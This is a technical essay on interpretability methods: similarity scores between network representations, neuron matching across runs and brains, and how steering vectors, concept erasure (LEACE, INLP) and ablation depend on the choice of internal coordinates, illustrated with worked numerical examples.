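Let X and Y be the matrices of the first and second networks' activations, with one row per input, one column per neuron, and each column's mean subtracted. The method uses part of the inputs to find the reordering of Y's columns that brings Y closest to X, then the best rotation or reflection, then the best linear map. All three searches have fast exact solutions. The last step is to apply each map to the remaining inputs and compare the errors.

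A larger class of maps that includes the smaller one can never do worse on the inputs used for fitting. A linear map between two layers of 768 neurons has 589,824 free entries and a rotation has 294,528 free angles, so part of any improvement from using a linear map could be overfitting. The linear map can then fit held-out inputs worse than the rotation does.

If the rotation predicts new activations well and the linear map does hardly better, the rotation is enough to explain how the networks differ. The two copies of Pythia-160M compared earlier came close to this. If both maps fit badly, the networks differ by something nonlinear or have learned different things.

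At a ReLU layer, one should also try reordering the neurons and scaling each by a positive factor. Rotations can't rescale individual neurons, so a poor fit by rotation could just mean that corresponding neurons have different scales in the two networks.

### What each similarity score ignores

Many papers report a single similarity score instead. Each score is unchanged by some class of maps, which can be identified from its formula. Below, ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries, and ‖M‖_* is the sum of M's singular values.

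**Canonical correlation** ignores every invertible linear map. Let the columns of U_X and U_Y be orthonormal bases for the spaces that the columns of X and Y span. The mean canonical correlation of two layers with d neurons each is

‖U_XᵀU_Y‖_* / d

An invertible map mixes the columns of X but leaves their span unchanged, so the score stays the same.

**Centered kernel alignment** (CKA), in its linear form, is

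‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

It ignores rotations, which don't change any of these norms, and uniform scaling, which cancels between numerator and denominator.

**Procrustes distance** is the error left after the best rotation or reflection Q:

min_Q ‖X − YQ‖_F

It ignores rotations but not scale. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, first remove scale by dividing X and Y each by its own norm.

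**Matching correlation** pairs each neuron i of one network with a different neuron π(i) of the other, and averages the correlations of the best pairing:

max_π (1/d) Σᵢ corr(xᵢ, y_π(i))

It ignores reordering and positive scaling of single neurons. At a SwiGLU layer, where signs are arbitrary, it should use absolute correlations.

The scores can disagree even for a layer with two neurons and four inputs. In this example, the first neuron's activations are (1, 1, −1, −1) and the second's are (1, −1, 1, −1). The table compares this layer with altered copies of itself. The Procrustes column uses normalized matrices, so 0 is a perfect match.

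| Change | Canonical correlation | CKA | Procrustes distance | Matching correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double both neurons | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Multiply the first neuron by 10 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Add the second neuron to the first | 1 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

Without normalization, doubling both neurons would give a Procrustes distance of 2.8.

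Duplicating neurons also changes CKA. A layer with 100 copies of the first neuron and one of the second gets the same 0.71 as the layer with the first neuron multiplied by 10, because both changes multiply that neuron's contribution to the dot products between inputs by 100. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, warn that such duplication can make two networks look different even when they contain the same set of distinct neurons. Duplication does not change how well a linear map fits. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that a linear CKA near 1 guarantees a good fit by rotation and uniform scaling.

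Klabunde and colleagues argue that a similarity score should ignore exactly the transformations that count as equivalences. By that standard, canonical correlation suits the final embedding of a language model, and CKA or normalized Procrustes distance suits a residual stream with RMSNorm. CKA is a poor fit for a ReLU layer. It ignores rotations, even though the activation function prevents them from being equivalences, and it penalizes rescaling of single neurons, even though the next layer can compensate for it.

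García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, adapt a comparison method that describes each input by its cosines with a fixed set of reference inputs, and so ignores rotations. Their version first divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, which makes it ignore the separate scales of the coordinates but no longer ignore rotations. They argue that this loses little in high dimensions, because some reordering of a random vector's entries comes close to any given rotation of it. However, the reordering can differ from vector to vector, and cosines are preserved only if a single reordering works for the input and all its references. Even so, their version improved the joining of networks trained on text in different languages.

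### Too few inputs for a linear comparison

In a 2019 paper on CKA, Kornblith and co-authors warned against similarity scores that stay the same under any invertible linear map. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Kornblith's team objected that these scores cannot distinguish between full-rank representations when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs.

Suppose two networks each have d neurons and receive the same N inputs, with d ≥ N. Suppose also that the first network's activation vectors x₁, …, x_N are linearly independent, as are the second network's vectors y₁, …, y_N. Each list can be extended to a basis of the d-dimensional space. Some invertible matrix A sends the first basis to the second, so Axᵢ = yᵢ for every input. A score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps must therefore treat the two representations as identical.

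Two networks can have a canonical correlation of 1 even if they have nothing in common. The second could have random weights, or the experimenter could have shuffled its inputs. Subtracting the means removes one dimension, so with 768 neurons, this can happen on as many as 769 unrelated texts.

Testing the linear map on held-out inputs reveals overfitting, because a matrix fitted to 500 unrelated pairs of vectors won't predict the 501st. Fitting the map on many more inputs than neurons also helps. Adding a penalty on the map, however, would make its fit depend on the coordinates, as with probes.

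Kornblith and co-authors also argued that scores should ignore only rotations, because stretching affects training. Gradient descent is affected by stretching but not by rotation, whereas Adam is affected by both. Their argument is about which solutions training reaches, while the case for using canonical correlation at the last layer is about which solutions give the same probabilities.

### Whether axes agree across networks and brains

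Two networks could represent the same information in subspaces that align perfectly while their neurons point in unrelated directions. CKA and canonical correlation can't detect this difference, so Khosla and Williams matched individual neurons between networks.

Soft matching can also compare layers of different sizes. Each neuron in a layer of n neurons has a weight of 1/n, which can be split among several neurons in the other layer. A simpler method pairs every neuron with its best partner and lets partners be reused, but this favours large layers. Suppose layers X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, and layer Z contains copies of all six. The simpler method scores both X and Y as perfectly similar to Z, while soft matching gives each a score of one half.

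To test whether the axes agree, researchers compared two image classifiers, then rotated one network's representation in small steps towards a random orientation and recomputed the score at each step. Even the best match between unrelated axes scores above zero, so the rotated version serves as the baseline. If only the subspaces agreed, rotation should make no systematic difference. But the score fell steadily for two copies of ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, in both early and late layers. It also fell between different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and between networks trained on different datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

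This shows that the axes agree more than they would by chance, though many neurons could still have no counterpart. It also fits Godfrey and colleagues' finding that reordering and rescaling explained much, but not all, of the difference between runs.

Khosla and Williams then compared four image networks with brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images. Linear prediction ranked the networks similarly in all three visual pathways they examined. Under soft matching, however, convolutional networks matched the pathway associated with object recognition better than transformers did, and all the networks matched that pathway better than the other two. The brain "neurons" were voxels, small volumes of tissue that each contain a great many cells, so this is not evidence about single brain cells. The main reason to trust soft matching here is that its ranking agrees with what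 neuroscientists already expected.

A later study, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), used several kinds of neural recording and found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. However, *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes one-to-one matching as problematic when a single model has to fit many individuals, while acknowledging the concern that linear maps are too flexible to tell mechanisms apart.

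### Why linear agreement can force the axes to agree

Yamins and Nayebi prove that under some conditions the choice between linear and neuron-level comparison hardly matters. If one linear map relates two ReLU networks' inputs to the activation function at one layer, and another does so at the next layer, then every neuron that the task uses in one network must have a counterpart in the other, up to scale.

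ReLU bends the function wherever a neuron's input crosses zero. If the first network has two neurons with inputs z₁ and z₂, its next layer's inputs bend along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. If the second network's neurons receive z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ instead, its next layer's inputs bend along the two diagonals. A linear map can't move or remove a bend, so no linear map can make the two next layers match.

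A neuron counts as used if the data fall on both sides of its zero line and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. The share of neurons guaranteed to match is m/d, where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the fewest used neurons that a network of that architecture needs to solve the task. If a task needed 600 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least 60% would match. Finding m for a real task would require searching all the networks that solve it.

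A second theorem assumes linear agreement only at the final layer and works backwards, matching the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. It also assumes that no layer contains redundant neurons, and it allows exceptions that have probability zero under randomly drawn weights. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks meet these assumptions. The version for approximate agreement also gives a weak bound for deep networks. If each layer can double the error, ten layers multiply the squared error in the bound by about a million.

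Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment on AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds. Linear maps between the networks fit well before each activation function but much less well after it. If every neuron in one network had been a positively scaled copy of a neuron in the other, the fit would have been just as good after the activation function. The networks' axes therefore agreed only in part, and they attribute the mismatch to directions that are specific to a seed and irrelevant to the task.

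The theorems cover neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks, and attention heads up to their internal changes of coordinates, but not the individual coordinates of the residual stream.

### When outputs are only nearly equal

If two models' probabilities are exactly equal, their final embeddings are the same up to a linear map, but this need not hold when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probabilities is merely small.

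Suppose two models both call an image a cat with probability 0.99999. The first gives "dog" a probability of 10⁻⁵ and "ship" 10⁻⁹, and the second swaps these values. The divergence between the models is only about 0.0001, because each label's contribution is weighted by its probability. But the log-odds of dog against ship are 9.2 in the first model and −9.2 in the second, and each model's embedding has to reproduce its own log-odds.

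Nielsen and colleagues build a family of such pairs. They arrange the label vectors in a circle around the origin and place each input's embedding near its label's vector. The second model has the same clusters in a different order around the circle. Lengthening all the label vectors makes both models more confident and brings their probabilities closer together, but doesn't change the embeddings.

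| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.318 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.317 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.317 |

The last column is the distance they propose instead. Choose a reference label y₀, and let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, across inputs, of the log-odds of y against y₀. The main term is the standard deviation, again across inputs, of

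log p(y | x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y | x)/ψ′(y)

where the primes refer to the second model. The distance takes the largest such value over the labels, along with similar terms for the reference label and for variation across labels. Rare labels count as much as likely ones, so the swap of dog and ship can't hide.

If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' embeddings, after each is converted to log-odds, is at most 2Mε, where M is the embedding's dimension. Dissimilarity runs from 0 for a perfect linear match to about 1 for none, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.00065 for an embedding with 768 entries. The theorem identifies what has to be close for the embeddings to match, but in practice it can't certify that two language models' embeddings do match.

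Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet18 classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two runs had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. The KL divergence between their output distributions was about 1.1, so the runs performed about equally well without assigning nearly equal probabilities. Two dimensions also force ten classes into a ring, which makes such rearrangements easier. On artificial data, wider networks had closer distributions and more similar embeddings.

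A language model assigns very low probability to most tokens after most texts. A small KL divergence between two models therefore constrains the log-odds between tokens that are plausible under both, but constrains other log-odds very little. Whether two word pairs have parallel differences depends on the log-odds after every text, including texts after which all four words are implausible. Two models can therefore make almost the same predictions without having the same parallel differences.

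Similar activations don't guarantee similar outputs either. In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) damaged language models and trained them to restore their original activations, reaching a CKA of about 0.99 at each layer. Their perplexity was still 100 to 10,000 times worse than the originals', and they almost never chose the same top token as the originals. Training on output probabilities instead brought perplexity within about 1% of the original, without aligning the activations any better. Rotating the activations doesn't change CKA, but the later weights are fitted to one orientation. A score that ignores a change of coordinates is therefore evidence of shared function only if the surrounding weights have changed to match.

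### Test inputs with a symmetry of their own

In the comparisons so far, both networks received the same labelled inputs, so the experimenter knew which activations corresponded. Sometimes researchers want to find the correspondence itself, as when they ask whether two people's experiences of colour have the same structure. They then use only the distances between inputs within each system, and look for the pairing of inputs across systems that makes the two sets of distances agree best.

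Xu and Kanan (2026) point out in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* that distances alone can't identify the correct pairing when the set of inputs is symmetric. Let D be the first system's table of distances, and let σ be a relabelling that leaves every distance unchanged, so that D(σ(i), σ(j)) = D(i, j). Applying σ before any pairing leaves the total error unchanged. If nine hues are evenly spaced around a circle, rotating the circle by one step is such a relabelling, so the data can't distinguish the correct pairing from the rotated one. Using 72 evenly spaced hues only adds more rotations.

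More computation doesn't help either. Searching from 64 times as many starting points left the error in the recovered pairing almost unchanged (0.638 against 0.623). Varying the colours' saturation and brightness does help, because the colours then no longer form a circle.

They tested this on 93 representations from 12 vision models. They split each representation's units into two halves and tried to match the colours between the halves, so the correct matching was known. With nine evenly spaced hues, 75% of the attempts misplaced at least half of the colours by a long way, compared with 2% for nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry. None of the 93 representations was exactly symmetric, so near-symmetry is evidently enough to cause these errors. The same risk applies to evenly spaced tones, orientations or directions of motion.

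### When a feature lands on the same neuron in every run

In an ordinary layer, the random initial weights determine which neuron comes to detect a given feature, so matching neurons across runs requires a search. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) ask what would make the same neuron detect that feature in every run.

Each layer studied has the weight matrix F + D ⊙ W, where F and D are fixed and shared by all runs, W is trainable, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. If F is large and random, each neuron starts with its own bias towards some function. Another neuron could still compute that function, but its trainable weights would first have to cancel that neuron's own bias, and training tends to favour small weights.

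Swapping two neurons causes an error roughly proportional to the squared distance between their rows of F, provided the fixed weights are much larger than the trainable ones. Differences between the rows matter only along directions in which the data vary. If two neurons' fixed weights differ only in other directions, swapping them causes no error, so the neurons are interchangeable in practice even though the architecture looks asymmetric.

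With m neurons and inputs that vary in k dimensions, the smallest gap between two rows scales at least as √k · m^(−2/k). For 64 neurons, this factor is 0.02 when k is 2 and 4.4 when k is 32, because random points crowd together more in a plane than in a high-dimensional space.

Bürgin and colleagues confirmed this by averaging the weights of two separately trained networks without reordering their neurons, which works only if matching neurons serve the same function in both networks. The averaged network was less accurate than the originals by 46.4 percentage points on two-dimensional data, 15.7 on eight-dimensional data and 6.1 on 32-dimensional data. On images of digits and on CIFAR-10, averaging without reordering worked almost as well as averaging after the best reordering, once the fixed weights were large enough. Fixing some weights at zero also broke the formal symmetry, but averaging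 those networks worked about as badly as averaging ordinary ones.

A claim such as "neuron 7 detects edges" could therefore hold across training runs, but only in a network built for it. Such a network is less flexible because, when the fixed weights dominate, it can't move far from its random starting features. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network of this kind can't approximate some functions well.

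## Steering and projection under a change of coordinates

Suppose two networks compute the same function in different internal coordinates. A researcher uses the same method to make a steering vector for politeness from each network's activations, then adds each vector at the same layer. If the two steered networks behave differently, the effect of steering depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

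To make this exact, let the second network's activations be T(h) = Ah + t, where A is invertible and the later weights compensate for T. An intervention replaces h with some I(h) in the first network. The matching intervention in the second network replaces T(h) with T(I(h)), because the later weights undo T. It is therefore

I′ = T ∘ I ∘ T⁻¹

I′ maps activations back to the old coordinates, applies the original intervention there, and maps the result to the new coordinates. A recipe is covariant for a class of maps if, for every T in the class, rerunning the recipe on the transformed activations gives I′.

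### The length of a steering vector

The simplest recipe adds the difference between two class means, v = μ₊ − μ₋, which becomes Av in the new coordinates. At steering strength α, the second network's activations become

Ah + t + αAv = T(h + αv)

This works for every affine map, as long as nobody rescales v.

Setting the vector's length to one changes this. Suppose two concepts have mean differences (1, 1) and (1, −1), both of length 1.41. The earlier shear, which adds the second coordinate to the first, turns them into (2, 1) and (0, −1), with lengths 2.24 and 1. Dividing each vector by its new length still gives the right direction, but the push is now 0.63 times its original size for the first concept and 1.41 times for the second. A researcher who steers both at strength 1 and finds the second concept easier to steer may only be measuring this difference.

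Even doubling every coordinate makes a unit vector half as large relative to the activations. The residual stream of a model with RMSNorm allows this rescaling. Multiplying the unit vector by a typical activation norm fixes the problem, since that norm doubles too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies the vector by the norm of each token's activation, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses the layer's mean norm.

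One can also fix the length of v without restricting the coordinates, by dividing v by its length after whitening, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is the covariance of the activations. The whitened length is the same in all coordinate systems, but it depends on the texts used to estimate Σ.

| Added vector | Changes of coordinates that preserve its effect |
|---|---|
| v | Any affine map |
| v at length one | Rotations, reflections, shifts |
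| v at the mean activation norm | Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling |
| v divided by its whitened length | Any affine map |

The third row excludes shifts because moving the origin changes every activation's norm. Measuring norms from the mean activation would allow them again.

Yao and colleagues point out that two well-known steering methods scale their vectors differently. Contrastive Activation Addition equalizes the lengths of vectors for different behaviours, but not across layers, although activations in the residual stream grow from layer to layer. Activation Addition does not rescale its vector, so the vector's length depends on the sampled activations. The same numerical strength is therefore not comparable between the two methods.

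### Steering with probe weights

A probe's weights w follow the readout rule, so adding them to the activations generally fails the test. The shear changes w = (1, 0) to (1, −1), and adding (1, −1) in the sheared coordinates has the same effect as adding (2, −1), rather than (1, 0), in the original ones. If another concept has the readout (0, 1), adding the probe's weights leaves its score unchanged in the original coordinates but lowers it by 1 in the sheared ones.

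Checking the probe's score wouldn't reveal the problem, because steering raises that score in every coordinate system, regardless of its effect on other concepts. In the original coordinates, the added vector is (AᵀA)⁻¹w, and w·(AᵀA)⁻¹w is positive for every invertible A.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe a related mistake from brain research in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their example, two channels record brain activity under two conditions. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's mean differs between conditions. Yet the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), because the channels' noise is correlated and the second channel helps to cancel it. Using both channels raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92. Someone who read the weights as a map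 of the brain would wrongly look for the condition's effect mainly in the second channel.

Multiplying the weights by the covariance corrects this. Within each class, the covariance matrix has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), and multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (0.42, 0). This vector points along the first channel, as the difference in class means does. For a single readout, Haufe and colleagues' general formula for the activation pattern is

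a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

They prove that, when means are zero, a is the only vector for which the remainder, h minus a times the score, is uncorrelated with the score. Like Σw, a follows the displacement rule, because its denominator is the same in all coordinates. Adding a to h raises the probe's score by exactly 1 in every coordinate system.

The result now depends on the texts used to estimate Σ. Suppose one coordinate measures politeness and the other formality, both with variance 1, and the politeness probe is w = (1, 0). The pattern is (1, 0) if the two are uncorrelated in the texts, but (1, 0.5) if their correlation is 0.5, so steering towards politeness then also makes the text more formal. Steering with a difference in class means has the same effect when the polite examples also tend to be formal.

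The pattern also depends on how one fits the probe. If a penalty makes w depend on the coordinates, multiplying by Σ doesn't remove that dependence. For an ordinary least-squares probe without a penalty, Σw is proportional to the difference in class means when Σ comes from the training data. Anyone with the labelled activations could then get the same direction by subtracting the class means, without fitting a probe.

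This is nearly true of penalized logistic probes too, at least in one large set. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained 150 probes on 25 reasoning tasks, at three layers of two language models. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference in means was 0.99, but the median between the pattern and the raw weights was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also varied more with the training data than the patterns did. Each probe had five versions trained on different subsets of questions. The median cosine between the weights of the two least similar versions was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns. The low cosines between weights and patterns are specific to the model's coordinates.

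*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compares steering with the difference in means, v, and with linear discriminant analysis, whose weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹v. The difference in means was stronger, which the paper attributes to the many samples needed to estimate the covariance Σ. Another possible reason is that Σ⁻¹v is a readout, so its components aren't a suitable displacement to add to the activations.

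Scaling probe weights more carefully solves only part of the problem. Yao and colleagues examine a method that normalizes a probe's weights and multiplies them by the standard deviation of the activations along the probe's direction, and find it compatible with rotations and uniform rescaling. This would be enough in a residual stream with RMSNorm, but not for the values inside an attention head, which can be transformed by any invertible matrix.

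### Removing a direction

To remove a concept, researchers often project activations onto the subspace perpendicular to its direction v:

h → h − v(v·h)/(v·v)

The length of v cancels, so normalizing v doesn't affect the projection. But the formula uses v both as the displacement to subtract and as the readout that determines how much to subtract. Orthogonal projection in the new coordinates therefore has the same effect as a projection in the old coordinates that defines right angles by the inner product uᵀAᵀAv. This matches ordinary orthogonal projection in the old coordinates for every v only if A is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform rescaling.

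Using a separate readout w removes this restriction. The projection matrix is then

P = I − vwᵀ/(wᵀv)

where wᵀv must not be zero. Under the two transformation rules, vwᵀ becomes AvwᵀA⁻¹ and wᵀv stays the same, so P becomes APA⁻¹, as covariance requires. This is an oblique projection, because it moves activations along v onto a subspace that need not be perpendicular to v. To allow shifts as well, one applies it to h − μ and then adds the mean μ back.

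If v = w = (1, 0), the two projections are the same in the original coordinates. After the shear, v is still (1, 0), but w is (1, −1).

| | Original | Projected | Sheared | Covariant projection | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Input 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Input 3 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

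Input 2 originally had no component along the direction being erased, so the covariant projection leaves its sheared activation (1, 1) unchanged. The orthogonal projection changes that activation to (0, 1), which is (−1, 1) in the original coordinates, so it has moved the input along the direction it was supposed to erase.

Yao and colleagues give the example of a study of refusal in language models, in which researchers add an unnormalized difference in means to cause refusals and project out the same direction to prevent them. The addition is covariant under every affine map, but the projection depends on an inner product. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, both interventions are covariant under every change of coordinates that preserves the model's function. To claim that they act on the same direction under any linear change of coordinates, the researchers would need to use an oblique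 projection.

### Erasing with the covariance

An oblique projection needs a readout, and *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) derives the best one for erasing a concept, so that no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess under any convex loss. The paper proves that this holds if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Among all affine maps that make the means equal, LEACE changes the activations least on average.

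For two classes, we can derive the method by considering edits that move activations only along the mean difference v:

h → h − v u·(h − μ)

The class means become equal if u·v = 1. If an inner product M defines squared length as xᵀMx, the mean squared change is

(uᵀΣu)(vᵀMv)

Only the first factor depends on u, so the best u is Σ⁻¹v/(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) for every M. LEACE is therefore the covariant projection with w = Σ⁻¹v, and the researcher doesn't have to choose an inner product. The general theorem covers more classes and edits in other directions.

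In the brain example, w is proportional to (1, 2). LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (−2x₂, x₂), and the orthogonal projection turns it into (0, x₂). Both make the class means equal. Within either class, −2x₂ is the best linear prediction of how x₁ differs from its class mean, so LEACE keeps the part of the first channel that can be predicted from the second. The orthogonal projection discards that part too. If both classes are equally common, the mean squared change is 2.67 for LEACE and 3.27 for the orthogonal projection.

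This difference can be large in language models. Belrose and co-authors erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer, using LEACE and an earlier method, SAL, which doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. The table gives the models' loss in bits per byte of text, and the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | No erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
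|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing random subspaces of the same dimension raised the loss by 0.02 or less in these four models. But random subspaces may contain little of the activations' variance, so this is a weak control. With LEACE, Pythia 12B did worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information alone could hardly have this effect, so even the smallest possible edit at each layer evidently did other damage.

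Making class means equal also doesn't remove all information about the class. Suppose a linear score is 0 for every member of one class, and −1, −1 and 2 for the three members of another. Both means are 0, but a random member of the first class scores higher than a random member of the second two-thirds of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC, and distinguishes equal means overall from equal means within each category of a task.

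The second distinction may explain a result from Belrose and co-authors. They erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, then measured how much a profession classifier's accuracy differed between women and men. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 for the existing classifier, but was 0.158 for one retrained on the erased embeddings. Gender could still be linearly readable within a profession, such as among nurses, even if the overall mean embeddings for women and men are equal.

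### Repeated projection

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), uses a linear classifier's weights instead of the mean difference. INLP, introduced in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020), trains the classifier, projects the activations onto the subspace orthogonal to its weights, and repeats with a new classifier. *Null It Out* explains that one round is often not enough because several directions can each partly capture the concept.

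In the brain example, projecting orthogonally to the weights (1, 2) turns the mean difference (3, 0) into (2.4, −1.2), so the classes still have different means and a new classifier can separate them. A second round removes the only remaining dimension and sets every activation to zero. LEACE removes only one dimension because it subtracts along v and uses w only to determine the amount. INLP subtracts along w, so its result depends on the coordinates even if each classifier's scores don't.

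Belrose and co-authors compared the two methods on BERT, with 18 part-of-speech tags. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always choosing the most common one. The results also differed on where BERT uses this information. When applied to one layer at a time, LEACE damaged word prediction most at layer 11, and INLP at layer 6. Since INLP deletes so many other dimensions, its peak is weaker evidence about where BERT uses parts of speech.

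*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) finds that a single orthogonal projection that removes the difference in class means prevents linear classification of gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also changes fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words than INLP does. The projection equalizes the class means in any coordinates, but its effect on the rest of the representation depends on which coordinates are used.

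### Directions that later layers ignore

Even with fixed weights and coordinates, different steering vectors can have the same effect. If moving activations along a direction n doesn't affect the later layers' output, adding v + n has the same effect as adding v. The final layer of ResNet-50 has many such directions, and adding any combination of them to a steering vector there doesn't change the prediction. Replacing v with Av, by contrast, requires a matching change to the weights.

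Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this ambiguity is very large. Adding a small multiple αv of the steering vector v to the activations changes the logits by about αJv, where the matrix J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. Adding any n with Jn = 0 to v therefore has no first-order effect on the logits. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that a nonzero n exists at a middle layer. J has far more rows than columns, so it could have full column rank, which would leave only n = 0. J also changes with the text, so n has to satisfy the equation for every text.

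They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steering at the middle layer for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each steering vector v was the mean activation difference over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added a random unit vector perpendicular to v, and used text classifiers to compare the trait with and without this addition on 100 new prompts. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

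Two independent samples of 100 scores from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so the added vectors had little detectable effect. But this would also happen if the vectors were too small relative to the activations. Adding a unit vector changes an activation of length 50 by 2%, and one of length 2 by 50%. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report the length of the activations or of v.

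It is also unclear how much v changed the trait scores. They say that steering reliably shifted behaviour, and they plot scores at strengths from 0 to 3, but they don't report an effect size comparing steered with unsteered text. Their sentiment comparison in Llama adds to the doubt. They replaced v with the first principal component of the activations, which had a cosine of −0.54 with v, and the scores differed by only 0.19. They take this as evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. But if v made text clearly more positive, one might expect a vector pointing partly the opposite way to make it more negative. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

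The logit results are clearer, because here the added vector was as long as v. Steering with v changed the logits, and adding the perpendicular vector changed them further, by 85 to 105% as much in Qwen and 54 to 84% as much in Llama. These directions therefore affected the later layers' computation.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector did. But replacing v both removes v's effect and adds the random vector's. If those two effects are equally large and unrelated, the total change is √2 times either one, which gives a ratio of 0.71 even if the later layers respond to every direction. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

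Their estimate that later layers don't use 86 to 94% of dimensions is also unreliable. It counts the directions in which activations vary, not those that affect the output, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown the two to be the same. With one activation from each of 200 prompts, activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 3,897 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look unused whether or not later layers use them. The percentages also don't match their counts, since 57 directions out of 4,096 would leave 98.6% unused, not 94.3%.

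In another test, on three kinds of prompts, the difference between the two versions reached a Cohen's d of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to more variable classifier scores. But more variable scores make Cohen's d smaller for a given difference in means.

Their more modest conclusion, that successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction for a concept, has better support elsewhere. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made steering vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt and tested them on 36 sets of two-choice questions. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall.

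Two different steering vectors can have the same effect on a target behaviour even if the later layers use every coordinate. For example, the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.5, but if a score equals the first coordinate, adding either vector raises it by 1. The vectors could still have different side effects through the other two coordinates, which a test of the target behaviour alone would miss.

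## Ablation and activation swapping under a change of coordinates

Steering and projection move an activation along a direction. Ablation replaces part of an activation to see how much the output depended on it. Zero ablation sets that part to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, usually a random one. When researchers choose the other input to carry one piece of information from one run into another, they call the swap activation patching or an interchange intervention.

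Zero, mean and resample ablation place different requirements on a change of coordinates. Suppose the change acts on the ablated part separately from the rest, turning its value u into S(u). An ablation that inserts c in the old coordinates has the same effect in the new ones only if it inserts S(c) there. Zero ablation therefore requires S(0) = 0, and mean ablation requires S to send averages to averages, as affine maps do. Resample ablation has the same effect under any invertible S, because it inserts the part's value from another input, and S transforms that value too.

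### Two neurons, three ablations

Suppose three inputs give two neurons the activations (1, 2), (1, 0) and (4, 1), and the output is 2h₁ + h₂. The third input's output is 9. The table shows this output after we ablate the first coordinate, taking the resampled value from the first input. The later layers compensate for each change of coordinates.

| Change of coordinates | Zero | Mean | Resample |
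|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| First neuron doubled | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 added to first neuron | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| First neuron cubed | 1 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 7.5 | 8 | 7 |

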